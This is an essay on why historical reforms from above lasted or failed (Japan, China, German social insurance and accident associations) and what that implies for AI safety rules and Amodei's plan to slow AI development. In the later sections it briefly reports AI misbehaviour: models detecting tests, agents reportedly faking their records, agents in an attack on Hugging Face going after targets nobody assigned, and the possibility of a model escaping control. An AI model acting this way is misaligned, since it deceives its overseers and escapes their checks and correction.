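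Some samurai rebelled. The largest revolt began in Satsuma in 1877 under Saigō Takamori, who had helped to found the new government, and a largely conscript army defeated it within eight months. The government had taken away the lords' armies in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, before it ended the stipends, so the samurai had fewer ways to resist. The bonds also gave former samurai and lords a reason to want the government to survive, since it owed them money. Many invested the bonds in new banks.

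Like the Russian landowners, Japan's reformers came from the class their reforms hurt. But a Russian landowner who drafted a fair charter lost land and got little in return, while a samurai who became a minister gained far more than his old stipend had been worth. Power in Japan moved from hereditary lords to central officials but stayed within the elite. Japan had no national parliament until 1890, and only about 1 percent of the population could vote in the first election.

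### Size and foreign threats

Differences in leadership do not fully explain why Japan centralised and China did not. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, argue that foreign threats affected the two countries differently because they differed in size. In their theory, the arrival of Western powers gave small states a clear reason to centralise and modernise but put conflicting demands on large ones. This could explain why Japan quickly unified after centuries of political fragmentation, while China, which had been centralised for much of its history, gradually disintegrated.

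In 1874 and 1875, the Qing court debated whether to spend its money on coastal or inland defence. Li Hongzhang wanted it for the navy after Japan sent troops to Taiwan. The general Zuo Zongtang wanted it for a campaign to retake Xinjiang, thousands of kilometres inland, where he feared Russian expansion. Both dangers were real. The court paid for Zuo's campaign and gave Li some money for ships. Japan's leaders disagreed about foreign policy too, but they did not have to defend a land frontier in Central Asia.

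The theory fits China and Japan well, but it is hard to test because Koyama and colleagues designed it to explain those two countries. Korea was smaller than Japan and faced strong foreign pressure, yet it lost its independence in 1910. A threat can give a small state a good reason to reform without giving its leaders the means or the time. But if size and geography did matter, Chinese officials might have struggled even with better institutions, and the contrast with Japan is weaker evidence against grafted reforms than it seems.

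### Reforms for strength and rules for safety

The Russian, Chinese and Japanese governments reformed to get stronger armies, more revenue or a more productive economy, and none of the reforms was mainly about safety. Rulers could also tell fairly quickly whether the reforms were working, from tax receipts and the outcomes of wars. It is harder to tell whether AI safety rules are working, because a developer that avoids a catastrophe may have prevented it or may simply have been lucky.

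Competition with foreign powers gave Japan's leaders a selfish reason to complete their reforms, because abolishing the domains helped them resist those powers. The closest match among AI safety rules is protecting model weights from theft, which developers want to do anyway. But a duty to pause helps a developer's rivals, so competition would push the developer to abandon it.

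## German social insurance: how a reform from above gained defenders

Between 1883 and 1889 Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the German Empire, persuaded parliament to pass three laws that insured workers against sickness, accidents, disability and old age. Like the rulers of Russia and Japan, he reformed from above to preserve the state, in his case from a growing socialist party. By the time the monarchy fell in 1918, the socialists he had tried to weaken were among the defenders of compulsory insurance, and it continued under the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and both postwar German states.

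### The votes Bismarck did not win

The socialists' share of the vote rose from 3.2 percent in 1871 to 9.1 percent in 1877. In 1878, after two attempts on the emperor's life, parliament passed the Anti-Socialist Law. Within a year the authorities had banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications, though socialists could still stand for parliament as individuals. Social insurance was the conciliatory part of the same policy. Bismarck wanted to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed" (quoted in Kersting 2025, *Bismarck’s Welfare State and the Socialists*).

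| Election | Socialist share of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1878 | 7.6% |
| 1881 | 6.1% |
| 1884 | 9.7% |
| 1887 | 10.1% |
| 1890 | 19.7% |
| 1898 | 27.2% |
| 1907 | 28.9% |
| 1912 | 34.8% |

In 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party. Bismarck lost office that year and the Anti-Socialist Law lapsed. By 1912 the socialists, now called the Social Democrats, also had the most seats.

The party might have grown anyway, because industry was growing. About 35 percent of blue-collar workers already had health insurance before the reform, through mines, guilds or factories. To separate the effect of the reform from that of industrial growth, Kersting therefore compared constituencies where the law insured many new people with those where it insured few, over seven elections from 1874 to 1890. Before the reform, the socialist vote moved similarly in both groups. Afterwards it rose more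 where more workers had gained insurance, while Bismarck's allies tended to lose votes.

Kersting attributes the electoral effect to voters crediting the socialists with the reforms. Bismarck had admitted in parliament that without social democracy even his modest reforms would not exist, and the party repeated the remark in its campaigns. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

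Bismarck thought his reform had failed to bind workers to the state. Some historians still call the policy a success, because the socialists became less radical and supported the government when war began in 1914. The party did change in this way, but that was not Bismarck's original aim.

### How socialists came to run the sickness funds

The sickness insurance law took effect in December 1884 and covered industrial wage earners. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers one-third. In the local funds, which took in many of the newly insured, workers' representatives also held two-thirds of the seats on the governing bodies, so they could outvote employers.

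The Social Democrats voted against all three insurance laws, mainly because they wanted broader ones. Many workers were also suspicious. *Bismarck’s Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) reports that 19 percent of workers stayed in voluntary funds in 1885, even though employers did not have to contribute to them. These funds also gave socialists somewhere to organise while their party was illegal. But by 1893 fewer than 10 percent of workers remained in them.

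As workers moved to the local funds, unions and Social Democrats competed for and won many of the workers' seats. These seats carried power because the funds hired clerks, contracted with doctors and decided what benefits to offer above the legal minimum. Steinmetz (1991) reports in *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* that by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and Social Democrats held positions in insurance funds, labour courts and other welfare bodies. A system built to weaken the Social Democratic Party was now giving its members jobs and experience, a case of conversion carried out by people with little power in national government.

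Wilhelm Möller's 1910 book was the best-known attack on socialist influence in the funds. A year later parliament required a fund's chairman to win a majority among the employers' representatives as well as the workers', but it left workers with two-thirds of the seats in the local funds.

Employers also had reasons to keep the system. Large companies and heavy industry in particular liked compulsory insurance because it stopped competitors from saving money by leaving their workers uninsured. A penalty that applies to both AI developers has the same advantage in the game described earlier.

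### Accident insurance run by employers

Before 1884 an injured factory worker usually had to prove his employer was at fault to get compensation, and few workers could afford a lawsuit. Employers complained that the cases they lost were unpredictable and expensive. The accident insurance law replaced these lawsuits with fixed payments, whoever was to blame. A worker who could never work again received two-thirds of his last wage. If an accident killed a worker, his widow received 20 percent of his last wage until she remarried, and each child received 15 percent until the age of 15, up to a total of 60 percent for the family.

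The sickness funds paid for the first 13 weeks after an accident. After that, employers paid through accident associations called *Berufsgenossenschaften* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012, *Incentives that Saved Lives*). Every firm in a covered industry had to belong to one. The associations set contributions, paid the pensions, wrote safety rules, employed inspectors and fined members that broke the rules. Votes rose with firm size, from one for a firm with 20 workers to 108 for a firm with 10,000. A government regulator, the Imperial Insurance Office, had to approve the scale of contributions. By 1914 there were 68 associations for industry, covering 9.2 million workers. This system is the closest historical parallel to letting AI developers write and enforce their own common safety rules.

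A firm's contribution depended on its wage bill and on a risk figure for its type of plant. A firm with a risk figure of 50 paid twice as much as a firm with the same wage bill and a figure of 25. But the figure reflected accidents at all plants of that type in the association, so a careful firm paid the same rate as a careless one.

Suppose 100 firms of equal size share a risk class. A machine guard costs 500 marks and would prevent accidents costing the association 5,000 marks. The firm that buys it saves only a hundredth of that, or 50 marks, so it loses 450 marks on the purchase. In a class of five firms it would save 1,000 marks, and the guard would be worth buying.

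The firm also had to wait for lower contributions, because associations revised the risk figures only every three to five years and the regulator insisted that they use accident records going back to the start of the system. A plant that had replaced its dangerous machines could still be paying for the accidents they had caused a decade later.

The regulator pressed for smaller classes, but the associations resisted. The association for smelting and rolling mills in the Rhineland and Westphalia put gun drillers in the same class as smelters of metals other than iron, although by its own figures the drillers' accidents were more than twice as costly. The regulator wanted the association to have 26 classes from 1900, then offered to settle for 13. The association accepted seven and did not move to 33 until 1910.

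Associations could also charge a dangerous firm extra or give a safe one a discount, but they seldom did. In 1914 one board explained that discounts would bring a flood of applications and only cause dissatisfaction. Fines were small, at about 51 marks for every million marks of wages in 1913.

### What happened to accidents

The recorded accident rate rose until 1907. In 1914, at 9.7 per thousand workers, it was still more than double what it had been when the system began. Minor accidents account for the overall increase. The rate of fatal accidents declined slowly, and the rate of accidents that permanently disabled a worker fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914.

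Guinnane and Streb distrust the figures for minor accidents because reporting habits can change. A worker with a bruise might report it or go back to work, whereas a death is hard to hide. Better equipment may also have turned some serious injuries into minor ones, which fits Guinnane and Streb's finding that minor accidents tended to rise when serious ones fell. The growth of dangerous industries explains very little of the change in the national accident rate, which would have followed almost the same path if every association had kept its original share of the workforce.

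They also followed each association over time to estimate the effect of its own decisions. They estimated that having 10 percent more risk classes reduced fatal accidents by 7.9 percent and serious ones by 12.2 percent, and that spending 10 percent more on enforcing safety rules, mostly on inspectors' pay, reduced them by 1.5 and 1.8 percent. The estimates for risk classes are less certain because they rest on a weaker statistical method and only some of the associations. Neither measure had a clear effect on the total number of accidents.

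The industry's own inspectors and prices could prevent deaths, but the associations were slow to use them. The published version of the study, *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives* (2015), blames both the law's faulty incentives and this early reluctance. The associations changed their behaviour only because a regulator kept objecting for decades. Nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without the associations, because no comparable group of German factories was outside the system.

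### Sickness insurance and the fall in deaths

The evidence on sickness insurance is better, because the law covered only some occupations. Bauernschuster and colleagues used death records from 36 districts of Prussia, the largest German state, from 1877 to 1900. They compared 13 groups of blue-collar workers and their families with public servants, who also tended to live in towns but did not get free medical care.

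Death rates in the two groups had followed similar paths before the law, apart from an unexplained jump in 1883. The insured did no better for the first two years after the law, but then their death rate began to fall faster. By the end of the century, insurance had cut it by 6.2 to 11.4 percent, about a quarter to almost half of the total decline among blue-collar families. Miners, who had had compulsory insurance since 1854, showed no substantial extra fall after 1884, which makes it more likely that insurance caused the faster fall, rather than some general improvement in working life.

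Healthier people might have moved into insured jobs, which would make insurance look more effective than it was. Bauernschuster and colleagues therefore also compared 441 counties by their share of blue-collar workers in 1882, before anyone could have moved for that reason. By this comparison, insurance prevented about 0.83 deaths a year per 1,000 people in an average county, or about a sixth of the total decline in the death rate up to 1904. This figure covers the whole population, most of whom had no insurance.

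Doctors of the time could cure few infections, so the size of the effect is surprising. The researchers think doctors helped mainly by teaching families how diseases spread. The insurance reduced deaths from tuberculosis by an estimated 27 percent, although there was no cure until 1946. Deaths from waterborne diseases did not fall, perhaps because families needed clean pipes as well as advice. Mortality fell more where funds spent more on doctors and treatment, but not where they spent more on sick pay.

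The funds also reached people at home through visitors, whom they employed to catch workers pretending to be ill. These visitors gradually began giving advice about medicine and hygiene as well. In 1896 a single fund in Leipzig made almost 230,000 visits. The account is plausible, but there is no direct record of what families learned, and in most of Prussia people without medical training certified the cause of death.

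### Why the insurance was hard to remove

Few workers could have known that their risk of tuberculosis had fallen, but they knew what it cost to see a doctor. Without insurance, a consultation cost an average blue-collar worker roughly 60 to 70 percent of a week's wage. An insured worker paid nothing at the visit, and he and his employer together contributed about 1.5 percent of his wages. Anyone who proposed abolishing the insurance would therefore have been asking workers to give up a benefit they could easily see.

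The offices mattered because they gave organised groups a stake as well. A union official who ran a fund understood its accounts, had staff and could object quickly if ministers tried to weaken it. He could defend the fund without approving of Bismarck or even of the original law.

Abolishing the insurance would also have hurt more people with each passing year. Suppose 1,000 workers a year become permanently disabled and each draws a pension for 20 years. After one year, abolition would hurt 1,000 pensioners, and after ten years, 10,000. Old-age insurance, which began in 1891, worked in a similar way, because workers built up a claim through years of contributions. Pensions were meagre at first, averaging only 18 percent of a wage, and few workers reached the qualifying age of 70. But a 40-year-old who had contributed for ten years already had a claim to defend. In Patashnik's account, such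 investments make a reform last.

In 1933 and 1934 the Nazis drove Social Democrats, trade unionists and Jews out of the funds and abolished the elected boards, but they kept the insurance itself. The benefits were evidently harder to attack than the jobs and board seats. West Germany brought back elected boards in the early 1950s, while East Germany merged the separate branches into a single state system.

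The insurance was also useful to every government that inherited it. Workers and employers paid most of the cost, and the benefits kept many people off tax-funded poor relief. So the insurance might have survived with fewer defenders, and one country's history is not enough to tell how much its defenders and its usefulness to governments each contributed. A safety rule that costs the government or its allies a great deal would be harder to keep in place.

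### Durable insurance and dangerous workplaces

The reform lasted without giving workers much more control over the dangers they faced. Owners still chose the machines, set the pace of work and could dismiss anyone. Workers had no vote on an accident association's contributions or management, though employers could now collectively impose safety rules on each other.

Bismarck wanted insurance without further factory regulation, which he thought would hold back industry. When an inspector warned him of a possible explosion at his own paper mill, he replied, "Where is danger ever completely ruled out?" After an 1878 law, Germany passed almost no new factory legislation for thirteen years, and the historian E. P. Hennock has argued that the insurance may have delayed it. Bauernschuster and colleagues found that deaths from disease fell, but they found no matching fall in accidental deaths. If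 anything, accidental deaths rose more in districts with many blue-collar workers, although the growth of heavy industry could explain part of that.

Parliament limited women's working hours after Bismarck left office in 1890, but men got no similar limit until 1919. Enforcement was often weak. According to a study cited by Steinmetz, inspectors in Bavaria found 2,396 violations of the rules on young people's work and schooling in 1905, but the courts convicted only 117 employers and gave them minimal fines.

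The accident law also protected owners by forbidding injured workers to sue them. One association paid about 182 marks per accident in 1886, while a private insurer had paid more than 500 in 1882 under the old liability rules. The two figures may cover different mixes of injuries, but Guinnane and Streb also conclude that accidents cost employers too little under the law to make factories as safe as the regulator wanted. Workers had good reason to defend their pensions, and employers had just as much reason to defend the limit on what an injury could cost them. Support from both groups secured the system, including the low cost of accidents to employers.

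## Strengthening the rules or changing who holds power

AI developers have a lot in common with the owners of mills and steamboats. A few people own the technology, and the people it could harm are numerous and unorganised. Governments also depend on the industry they are supposed to restrain, as Britain did on cotton exports and California's budget does on AI investment. The companies have far more money than their regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the European Union set aside about €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

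### How AI differs from mills and steamboats

Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802 but did not introduce salaried inspectors until 1833. The 31-year delay harmed many children, but the dangers they faced in the mills had changed little, so the law still fitted the problem when it began to work.

AI changes much faster. Researchers often measure its progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 13-fold in the 15 months between the veto of California's SB 1047 and the start of SB 53. The estimates rest mainly on software tasks, so they may overstate the change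 in other kinds of work.

The small number of frontier developers makes inspection easier. Four inspectors had to cover about 3,000 mills, but a regulator could keep a full team inside every frontier developer. The small number also makes lobbying easier, because a few rich companies can agree on what they want.

The danger is harder to see in AI than in a factory. A factory inspector could find a hidden child or look at a clock, but an AI inspector has to judge what a model might do in situations nobody has tried, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Computers keep more detailed records than mills did, which helps inspectors, but OpenAI's agents reportedly faked parts of theirs.

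Mill workers also tipped off inspectors, and no mill could run without the workers. An AI developer may eventually need far fewer researchers, so fewer people would be able to report a danger or threaten to quit.

The most serious difference is that some mistakes with AI might be permanent. Engineers learned from boiler explosions and built better boilers, but nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a capable model that escaped its developer's control might be impossible to shut down everywhere. The industrial cases are therefore a better guide to repeated accidents and cheating than to a single catastrophe.

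### Who would defend AI safety rules

German social insurance lasted partly because workers and union officials would have lost something if it ended. AI safety rules could also have defenders, but most of them would benefit from only part of a rule.

| Group | What it could gain | What it would probably defend |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Fees | A duty to test models |
| State attorneys general | Public support, and penalties for the state | Their power to investigate and sue |
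| Safety staff | Influence and protection from dismissal | Whistleblower rights and time for testing |
| Insurers | Fewer claims | Precautions against losses they cover |
| Voters | A lower risk of disaster | Rules that a recent accident has made familiar |

Of the groups in the table, only voters have a strong interest in a duty to stop training, and they are hard to organise. R Street, a free-market research organisation, cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and only 25 percent rated the benefits as high. Such widespread worry can help pass a law, but keeping the law strict afterwards requires people who read the amendments, and few voters do.

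State attorneys general are better placed because they have legal powers and their own reasons to use them. Congress could still override the state AI laws they enforce.

Safety staff can sometimes influence other companies as well as their own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei's method only works while companies compete for staff.

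Legislators could create stronger defenders of AI safety rules by giving people a financial stake in them. American securities law pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties when their tips lead to large cases, and an AI law could do the same. Injury lawsuits also give victims and their lawyers a reason to resist weaker rules. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says he wants to keep this liability alongside new regulation: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability."

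### Private inspectors with a public licence

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in Trump's White House, has proposed a plan for private governance. A government would license private bodies to set safety standards and inspect the developers that joined them, and it could withdraw the licence of a body that was too lenient. Developers that joined would gain protection from some lawsuits, which Amodei opposes. California's SB 813 gives audited companies a weaker form of this protection.

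Private bodies are attractive because they could hire experts at market pay and revise their standards faster than a legislature could. In FAI's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025), Ball adds that AI is "a governance technology", because inspectors will have advanced AI too. If AI speeds up inspection as much as development, the difference in speed between them matters less.

But developers would choose which body to join, so the bodies could compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Ball answers that a lenient body could lose its licence and therefore its whole business. That threat works only if the government can recognise poor inspections, which requires the public experts whose shortage the plan was supposed to get around.

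JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, discusses sunrise clauses, which stop a law from taking effect until the regulator shows it can enforce the law. Such a clause would prevent a law from existing only on paper, but it would also let opponents delay the law indefinitely by refusing to fund the regulator.

### Rules that survive a hostile government

*AI policy must fail gracefully*, published in Asterisk in May 2026, argues that legislators should assume that someone who dislikes a rule will one day run the agency in charge of it. It applies to law the same principle engineers use when they design aircraft to land after losing an engine.

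Its best example is the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department issued no final decision within 180 days, the employee could go to a federal court. Officials could still make a quick, bad decision to reject the complaint, but they could not block it by doing nothing. The bill also covers serious dangers that break no existing law, which matters because so few AI laws exist.

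Asterisk also proposes technical help for people outside the executive branch. Congress could revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science from 1972 to 1995, and pay for a network of experts that state attorneys general and courts could consult. The office closed when Congress stopped funding it, which is a limit of this approach. The network would be based at the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president appoints.

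Asterisk accepts that dividing authority would slow down a good government as well as a bad one, but considers this acceptable while nobody knows which rules will work. The slowness would do more harm in an emergency, when several authorities might each wait for another to act.

### Institutions before technical solutions

Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend. *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (Casper, 2025) argues that this work gets too much attention. A perfectly aligned model would still be dangerous if its owner were malicious or careless, or if many harmless decisions combined to cause a disaster. Nuclear weapons and power stations reliably do what their operators want, but the danger of nuclear war remains. Casper would put government expertise, transparency and disaster planning first.

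One critic replied to Casper that, in research on dangerous viruses, some people have to invent secure laboratories while others persuade scientists to use them, and a failure by the second group does not make the first group's work pointless. Casper agreed that technical solutions should exist, but he thought it more likely than not that existing alignment methods were already good enough, and that better ones could speed up AI development and make misuse more harmful.

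The attack on Hugging Face a year later is evidence against the first belief, because the agents attacked targets nobody had given them. It also supports Casper's wider argument, because OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and had not monitored every test.

A second critic doubted that the work would never end. He expected that within a few decades people would have AI able to solve most coordination problems, so today's institutional difficulties would no longer matter. Casper thought it unlikely that ordinary institutions would lose their role, and warned that people could use such predictions to justify harmful actions. Even if the critic is right, safety rules would have to last until such AI exists.

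### Rules written by the companies they cover

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some public goals over others. The channel they mentioned most often was agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials discuss.

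In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence on regulation in 100 published articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They drew up a list of 27 patterns and found 249 cases, according to a summary on the AI Accountability Lab's site. This establishes that attempts at influence were common around those events, but it cannot show how often they changed a rule or how common they were at quieter times.

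Free-market critics fear the opposite result, rules so demanding that only the largest companies can follow them. R Street borrows an old comparison with American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because they sold alcohol illegally. It compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists because their sincere worries could help established companies shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan website, reports a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. He argued that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let those companies write the rules and keep others out.

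So far, the American record fits the fear of weak rules better than it fits Le Pogam's fear. Lobbying removed most of the expensive parts of SB 1047, and SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. Le Pogam's fear could still come true for a company that has just grown large enough to face those duties, since a large legal department is a bigger burden for it than for OpenAI.

Capture is not always complete, either. British mill owners narrowed the fencing law but failed to get rid of Leonard Horner. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) do not want to rely on such partial victories, and argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* that AI policy has to confront capitalist interests and bring the technology's infrastructure under democratic control. That would remove the private owners behind the capture, but control of the state would matter far more.

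### Unions, public movements and a ban

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson propose a less drastic way to shift power. They argue that new technology has made most people better off only when workers and citizens could bargain with its owners. They call groups that can stand up to owners "countervailing powers". British workers' real wages grew little in the early decades of industrialisation, and grew faster after unions and voters became stronger. For digital technology, Acemoglu and Johnson recommend stronger worker organisations, a tax on digital advertising, breaking up the largest technology companies, and public support for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

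A union can strike, sue and remember a broken promise, so it could give AI safety rules the organised support they lack. But unions exist mainly to protect jobs and pay. A union might accept the use of a dangerous model in return for a promise of no redundancies, which would not protect anyone else at risk. It also took British workers most of a century to gain this power, and AI may make strikes less effective.

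A political movement can grow faster than a union, especially if it has a simple demand. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar describes the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". Voters can understand a ban more easily than a reporting threshold and can notice if Congress abandons it. The ban's weakness is that a court would need a test for whether humans can control a model, and someone would have to apply that test before the model exists. A movement can succeed without first taking power, as the Ten Hours movement did when it won its main law before most factory workers could vote.

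### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on binding international rules before something goes badly wrong. They argue that the United States does not want an agreement that limits its companies, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. A crisis could briefly change both positions.

They do not want a crisis, but they advise preparing for one by drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly, agreeing in advance on which risks are unacceptable, and building tools to shut down a model. They would also give AI safety and security institutes a formal role in emergencies, with the triggers for emergency powers fixed beforehand and subject to democratic accountability. They include the COVID-19 pandemic in their study as a warning, because the international response was badly coordinated.

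The first real crisis could be one from which nobody recovers, and a smaller one might not prompt enough change. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. But the attack also led to longer pauses, a lawsuit and calls for stricter laws, and the people who used the opportunity were those who already had a statute, an investigation or a draft ready. Preparation takes few resources, and it remains useful if one of the other approaches succeeds first.

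### Amodei's plan to slow development

In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, whose company is a leader in the AI industry, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Three months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

He had not supported a pause in 2023. He writes that the question then was "what would you do with the extra time?", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By September 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He had become more worried because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which he called recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of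 agents could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer admits outside evaluators who can check that it is keeping its promises.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
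- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, that each side can verify.

The evaluators matter most for the second step, because they could confirm to each developer that its rivals were waiting too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would also keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that the United States would not lose its lead in a slowdown.

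In November he proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety standards that developers must meet before going further. According to Common Dreams, the government could block models that failed independent tests. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety research.

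To see how the length of the wait matters, suppose the first new model takes 120 days to build and each model helps build the next one in half the time.

| Waiting period | Time to build four models in a row |
|---|---|
| None | 225 days |
| 14 days | 267 days |
| 90 days | 495 days |

Without a wait, successive models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to develop, and the times keep shrinking. A 90-day wait limits the chain to about four models a year, however capable they become, while a 14-day wait would allow about 26. The example assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait. In practice, people and older models could continue that work, so a real wait would slow progress less.

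Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the company's own limits to cost it much, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

### Objections to the plan

Governments have shown little enthusiasm for the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. This may improve a bill's chances, but the president could still veto it.

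Developers also mean different things by "slowing down". Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would then still use their most capable models internally, where much of the danger in Amodei's argument lies. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, and Anthropic released two new frontier models in November.

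Thezvi supports the five principles but does not see what would make them effective. A company could satisfy a risk assessment rule with a document written for the regulator, and he says Anthropic already keeps one framework for SB 53 and another for its own use. He also reports that developers, partly to protect their secrets, have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

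Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Thezvi asks how the company would recognise this, and whether Amodei would support a pause that included China.

Some critics suspect that a leading company simply wants to protect its position. The speed limit is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leader while rivals catch up. Smaller developers would find it harder to pay for audits and evaluators, which is better evidence for the critics' suspicion.

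### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the hurry is mistaken. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. A new model can appear in months, but hospitals, banks and factories need much longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People can stay in control during that time by limiting what AI systems may do, monitoring them and checking their work.

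If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, ordinary, gradual regulation may be enough, and the industrial comparisons become more useful. Legislators could correct a weak law after the first accidents, as Congress did with steamboats. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, for instance through better cyber defences, instead of restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and fail badly if anyone got around them.

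Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest within AI companies. According to Amodei, AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026, and a developer can start using a new model internally without persuading a hospital or a bank to adopt it. The events of that summer also came early for a technology whose dangers were supposed to arrive slowly. But companies caught and fixed the failures with familiar methods such as monitoring and network controls, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Faster coding also doesn't necessarily speed up research as much, because experiments still take time and computing power.

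### The case against moving power

Giving developers' decisions to the wrong people could make AI less safe. Le Pogam also objects that in his plan, Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A state that owned the only frontier models would have no competitor and might treat every failure as a military secret. The Soviet state both owned and regulated the Chernobyl reactor. Officials had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but they did not properly warn the operators.

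A new institution could also lock in a bad design. Casper notes that earlier AI safety research concentrated on problems with little resemblance to today's. An agency created in 2023 might have built its whole system around release and paid little attention to the internal tests that went wrong in 2026. Waiting to learn more, the usual answer, may make power harder to move later, because developers become richer and governments more dependent on them.

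Finally, there may be no time to change who holds power. Nationalising a developer or rewriting its ownership could mean years of lawsuits, and its best staff might leave. This is a strong argument against changing who owns AI companies, but a weaker one against changing who makes a particular decision. Amodei's proposal to let the government block unsafe models would change who decides, much as the steamboat Act of 1852 did, so it goes further than adding a rule to an existing institution.
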